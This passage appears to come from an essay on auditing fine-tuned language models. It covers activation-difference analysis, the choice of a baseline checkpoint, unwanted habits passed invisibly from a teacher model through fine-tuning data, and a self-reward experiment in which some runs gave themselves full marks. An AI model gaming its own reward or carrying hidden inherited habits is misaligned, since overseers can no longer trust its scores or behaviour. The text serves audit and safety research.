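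An auditor who has the weights of both models can also compare their activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that when a model has been fine-tuned on a narrow subject, the change in its activations can reveal that subject. This could give an auditor a lead before any odd behaviour appears. Activations can also retain traces of training order. A long reinforcement-learning run on many kinds of task may leave a less readable difference in activations.

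It isn't always obvious which earlier copy of a model to use for comparison. In one of their programming tests, Yue and colleagues compared a trained model with its starting point, which had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and so may already have contained strategies that DeepSeek-R1 learned through reinforcement learning. GPT-5.5 poses a similar problem. The goblins had entered its fine-tuning data, so a comparison that began after fine-tuning would have missed that step.

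Distillation experiments with number lists showed that fine-tuning data can pass on habits without any visible sign. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two unwanted habits of Google's Gemini largely to the teacher model that had written its fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, the habits disappeared when a different teacher wrote the answers, but not when the prompts were dropped. An auditor should therefore ask for a copy of the model from the end of each training stage and the name of any model that supplied the data.

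Even a complete set of copies doesn't explain why training went one way rather than another. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times from the same starting weights, on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. The model scored its own answers from 0 to 9, and those scores were its reward. The request for a score had two wordings, each used in 30 runs. Before training, the model always denied having feelings. Afterwards, many versions claimed to have them. One style of answer expressed love for the universe, and another gave itself full marks. Zhong describes this as a toy project, and a model that sets its own reward probably drifts much more than one with an outside grader. But the differences between runs with the same wording must have come from chance events during training, and no comparison with the starting model could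 have predicted them.
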